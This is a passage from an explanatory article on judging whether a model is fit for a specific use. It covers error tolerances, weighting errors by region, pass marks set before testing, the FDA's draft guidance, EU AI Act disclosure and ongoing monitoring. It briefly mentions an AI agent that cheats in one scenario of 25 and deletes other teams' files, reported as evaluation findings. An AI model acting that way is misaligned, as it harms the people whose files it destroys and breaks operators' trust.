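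One number can also be enough to rank models that are far apart. An evaluator can check the ranking by calculating how much the weights would have to change to reverse it, like the 40 per cent for coding in the example above. If only unreasonable weights would reverse the ranking, it is reliable. One number also works for long-term trends, because models from different years differ by much more than the leading models of one month.

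When two models nearly tie on a general index, the index is a poor reason to prefer either, and a user should compare them on the tasks they need done. A single average is also not enough when good results on one task can't make up for bad results on another. If an agent deletes other teams' files, a company that wants it to manage shared storage gains nothing from its honesty in the other 24 scenarios.

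## How is a model judged fit for a particular use?

A model is fit or unfit only for a particular use. An agent that cheats in one scenario out of 25 may be a good choice for answering emails and a bad one for managing shared storage, and the same applies to models that predict numbers. Regulators call the particular use the context of use. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines it to include what the model predicts, how people will use the predictions and what other evidence they will have.

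Judging whether a model is fit for a particular use starts with the decision it will inform. Suppose a seal in the machine from the four-load example fails above 90 °C, and the engineers want to approve any setting for which the surrogate predicts 84 °C or less, without further checks. They can get a definite answer to "Can we approve settings this way at load levels A to D?" but not to "Is the surrogate accurate?"

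### From the cost of an error to a tolerance

A ruined seal is expensive but not dangerous, so the engineers accept a risk of about one in 700 at a setting where the model predicts exactly 84 °C. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, about one in 740 will be more than three standard deviations above zero, so the 6 °C margin must be at least three times the RMSE. The tolerance is therefore an RMSE of at most 2 °C.

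The surrogate's overall RMSE of 1.10 °C is well below this limit. An engineer who relied on that figure would estimate the risk to the seal at about one in 40 million. But at level D, where the RMSE is 6.0 °C, the true risk is about one in six.

A model can meet a limit on RMSE and still make some larger errors. With an RMSE of 2 °C, about 5 per cent of errors are larger than 4 °C. If single errors above 2 °C were unacceptable, level C would be a problem too, because an RMSE of 1.5 °C puts 18 per cent of errors above 2 °C. Such a use needs a limit on a high percentile of the error instead. The direction of the error can also matter, since here an overestimate only wastes some of the machine's capacity, while an underestimate can ruin the seal.

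### Weighting regions by frequency and stakes

The overall RMSE assumes that level D makes up 2 per cent of use, as it does in the test set. Suppose it really makes up 20 per cent, and the other three levels keep their proportions. Their combined mean squared error is 0.493, so:

MSE = 0.8 × 0.493 + 0.2 × 36 = 7.59

The overall RMSE is then 2.76 °C, which exceeds the limit, although the surrogate hasn't changed. The overall RMSE stays within the limit only while level D makes up less than about 10 per cent of use.

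Stakes work in the same way as frequency. If the cost of an error grows with its square, the expected cost is proportional to Σᵣ wᵣ cᵣ MSEᵣ, where wᵣ is a region's share of use and cᵣ is the cost per squared degree there. The table gives this sum for the surrogate and for the engineers' older formula, with a cost of 1 except where stated:

| Use | Surrogate | Older formula |
|---|---|---|
| Level D is 2% of use | 1.20 | 2.04 |
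| Level D is 20% of use | 7.59 | 4.60 |
| Level D is 2% of use, but errors there cost ten times as much | 7.68 | 4.92 |

The surrogate is the better model until level D makes up more than about 6 per cent of use, or errors there matter about three times as much as errors elsewhere. Using the surrogate at levels A to C and the formula at level D would beat using either one alone. But a model can beat its baseline and still be unfit. At level D, the formula's RMSE of 4.0 °C is lower than the surrogate's but still twice the tolerance.

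### When is it safe to neglect rare cases?

Weighting errors by frequency alone can be justified. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* holds that a surrogate's accuracy matters most where the inputs are probable. Engineers in that field use surrogates to calculate, for example, how uncertainty about the stiffness of an artery wall affects the artery's radius under pressure. They average the output over all possible inputs, weighted by probability. The review compares two regions of similar size, one with about a tenth of the total probability and the other with about a millionth. The same error affects the average about 100,000 times as much in the likely region.

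The review makes an exception for rare regions where the output is large enough to offset the small probability. Safety decisions often fall under this exception, because the output that matters is the cost of a failure. Suppose a pipe bursts only in a region with a one-in-a-million probability, and a burst costs £1 billion. The expected cost is £1,000 per pipe. A surrogate that wrongly predicts safe pressures in that region could get the average pressure almost exactly right but would put the expected cost at zero.

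### A 10 per cent limit for sea levels

Petersen and colleagues give a numerical criterion for their coastal-ocean surrogates. They write that a surrogate that keeps 90 per cent of the physics model's skill would raise the RMSE against real measurements by less than 10 per cent. Because the physics model has its own errors, there is little point in imitating it perfectly.

The increase was below 1 per cent at three stations between Denmark and Sweden, about 7 per cent at two in the North Sea, and 12 per cent at a third North Sea station, IJVA. Near Venice, it was 12 per cent with one surrogate and 5.6 per cent with another. With the better Venice surrogate, the average increase over the seven stations is 4.6 per cent, so the average would pass even though IJVA fails.

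Petersen and colleagues then suggest that the increase at IJVA, from 14.7 to 16.4 cm, could be acceptable in practice. The extra 1.7 cm may be harmless, but they don't tie this judgement to a particular decision. They also made it after seeing the result, and a limit that can be relaxed whenever a model misses it can't rule out any model.

The criterion is also looser than it sounds. If the surrogate's departures from the physics model are unrelated to the physics model's own errors, the squared errors add up:

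(surrogate's RMSE)² = (physics model's RMSE)² + (RMSE between the two models)²

A 10 per cent increase in RMSE therefore allows the two models to differ by √(1.1² − 1), or 46 per cent, of the physics model's RMSE. At the North Sea station J61, where that RMSE is 16.4 cm, the surrogate could typically differ from the physics model by 7.5 cm and still pass. Because the limit is relative, it allows the largest differences where the physics model is least accurate.

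Passing would not show that a surrogate is fit for flood warnings either. The Adriatic surrogate imitates a version of the model used in a system that protects Venice from flooding, where nearly all the risk falls on a few days a year. Petersen and colleagues trained their surrogates to do well on average and leave better performance in extreme events to future work. A flood agency would need a separate limit for dangerous conditions that it can recognize in advance, such as hours with strong Sirocco winds.

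### Setting the pass marks first

Before testing, the engineers should write down the limit for each region, how they will allow for chance, and what they will do if the surrogate fails. They might decide that the surrogate passes at a load level if the whole 95 per cent interval for its RMSE lies below 2 °C, and fails if the whole interval lies above. If the interval includes 2 °C, they need more test cases.

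By this rule, the surrogate passes at levels A, B and C, where the intervals end at 0.53, 0.89 and 1.8 °C. It fails at level D, where the interval starts at 4.6 °C.

Each scenario also needs its own pass mark and test data. If all the test cases come from one machine in winter, the verdict doesn't apply to a second machine or a hot summer. If the engineers plan to search thousands of settings for the best one, they need a test that imitates the search, because the search will favour settings whose temperatures the surrogate underestimates.

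### What should the engineers do about level D?

They could reject the surrogate and go back to the older formula, but that would make the predictions worse in 98 per cent of cases, and the formula also fails at level D. Rejecting it makes sense if the machine will run mostly at level D, or if operators can't tell the load level before they need the prediction.

They could instead bar the surrogate from level D and run the slow simulation there. The surrogate's RMSE over the remaining cases is 0.70 °C, but the extra simulations limit how much time it saves. If a share w of the predictions needs the simulation, the whole job can be at most 1/w times as fast as simulating everything, even if the surrogate takes no time. The limit is 50 times as fast when level D is 2 per cent of use, but only five times when it is 20 per cent. The software should block the surrogate at level D, because it will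 otherwise return a temperature that looks just like its other predictions. The engineers should also check the heaviest loads within level C, where the error may already be well above that level's average.

More training data at level D could remove the need for a bar, but only if it cuts the RMSE to a third of its present value. If the RMSE is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training cases, that takes nine times as many cases at level D. If it is inversely proportional to the fourth root, that takes 81 times as many. The engineers can roughly estimate the rate by retraining the surrogate on half of their present cases at level D and measuring how much worse it does. More cases may hardly help if the surrogate lacks an input that matters at heavy load, such as coolant flow.

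A retrained surrogate also needs a new test. If its RMSE at level D is 1.5 °C, about 31 fresh cases are enough to put the whole confidence interval below 2 °C. If its RMSE is 1.8 °C, it takes about 190.

For the stated use, the surrogate is fit at levels A to C and unfit at level D. The best course is to bar it at level D and gather data there at the same time, because each simulation run in its place also provides a new case for training or testing. If level D makes up 20 per cent of use, barring the surrogate requires more simulations, but the new cases arrive ten times as fast.

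### The FDA's credibility framework

FDA guidance sets out a similar procedure in seven steps. A company defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the risk, plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The guidance covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery, such as a model that only suggests which molecules to make.

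Risk has two parts in this framework. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The FDA illustrates them with two invented cases:

- A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every trial participant has had to spend 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants a model to decide who can safely go home. Nothing else informs the decision, so influence and consequence are both high, and so is the risk.
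- A manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial of an injected drug. A wrong volume would also be serious, but staff separately measure a sample from each batch. Influence is therefore low, and the risk is medium.

The FDA recommends stricter pass marks for riskier models, but it gives no figures and doesn't prescribe a measure. Choosing the measure is a large part of the judgement. If 2 per cent of the trial participants would have the reaction, a model that classified everybody as safe to send home would be right 98 per cent of the time but miss every reaction. The company therefore needs to set a limit on the share of reactions the model can miss.

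The guidance sets some conditions for the evidence. Test data should be independent of the development data, for example because they come from a different clinical trial or health system. Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should evaluate how well the two perform together.

If a model falls short, the FDA lists five possible responses. For the surrogate at level D, they might look like this:

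| Response | At level D |
|---|---|
| Add other evidence, so that less depends on the model | Fit a thermometer near the seal |
| Test more rigorously or add training data | Run more simulations at heavy load |
| Add controls that reduce the risk | Approve only settings with a prediction of 72 °C or less, a margin of three times the RMSE |
| Change the modelling approach | Train a separate surrogate for heavy loads |
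| Reject or revise the context of use | Bar the surrogate from level D |

The ideas of a question of interest, a context of use and model risk come from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The FDA adapted the standard's main concepts for AI models in drug development.

The guidance is not binding. It has been a draft since January 2025, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists it as still unfinished. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs (FDA, 2026).

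### What must sellers disclose under the AI Act?

Unlike the FDA's guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding, but its provisions on reporting accuracy mostly concern disclosure. They apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 15.3*, the instructions for use must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the measures behind them. The European Commission's *Article 13* page adds two requirements that matter for performance in particular regions. The instructions must describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, but only "when appropriate", give the system's performance for specific persons or groups.

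None of these provisions sets a minimum accuracy or specifies which groups to report. Suppose a company sold a high-risk system with the error rates of IBM's 2017 face program. It could declare the overall error rate of 12.1 per cent, and a buyer would learn of the 34.7 per cent rate for darker-skinned women only if the company judged that breakdown appropriate or listed the weakness among the known circumstances that affect accuracy. The provision on groups covers only groups of people, so a weakness under heavy load or in bad weather would have to appear among those circumstances.

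The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A regulation amending the Act postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to make technical standards available to companies first. Until the requirements apply, a buyer who wants results by region may have to ask for them in the contract.

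### When does a verdict need renewing?

A model judged fit for a use can become unfit even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose the engineers install a cheaper seal that fails above 86 °C but keep approving settings up to 84 °C. The margin shrinks to 2 °C and the tolerance to 0.67 °C. The surrogate then fails at level B, because its RMSE there is still 0.80 °C, which exceeds the new tolerance.

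A change in how often each level occurs, by contrast, alters the overall RMSE but not the RMSE at each level, as long as the cases within each level stay similar. Judgements made by region therefore stay valid longer than one based on the average. If level D goes from 2 to 20 per cent of use, the ban on using the surrogate there still makes sense, although it now applies to a larger share of cases.

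The surrogate needs a new test when it or the machine changes. The FDA recommends continuous monitoring for models that companies use throughout a drug's life, especially in manufacturing, with a plan that states which measures to check, how often, and what result triggers a retest. Riskier models need closer oversight. After a significant change, the company may have to repeat some of the original steps, including retraining and testing.

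The engineers could simulate 30 randomly chosen cases a month at each permitted level and retest the surrogate if the RMSE at any level exceeds 2 °C. At level C, where the RMSE is usually 1.5 °C, this would cause a false alarm about once in 180 months if the errors are normally distributed. If the RMSE there rose to 2.5 °C, the check would detect the rise within a month 94 per cent of the time. The engineers have to check each level separately because the RMSE over all 90 cases would typically rise only from 1.0 to 1.5 °C, which is within the limit.
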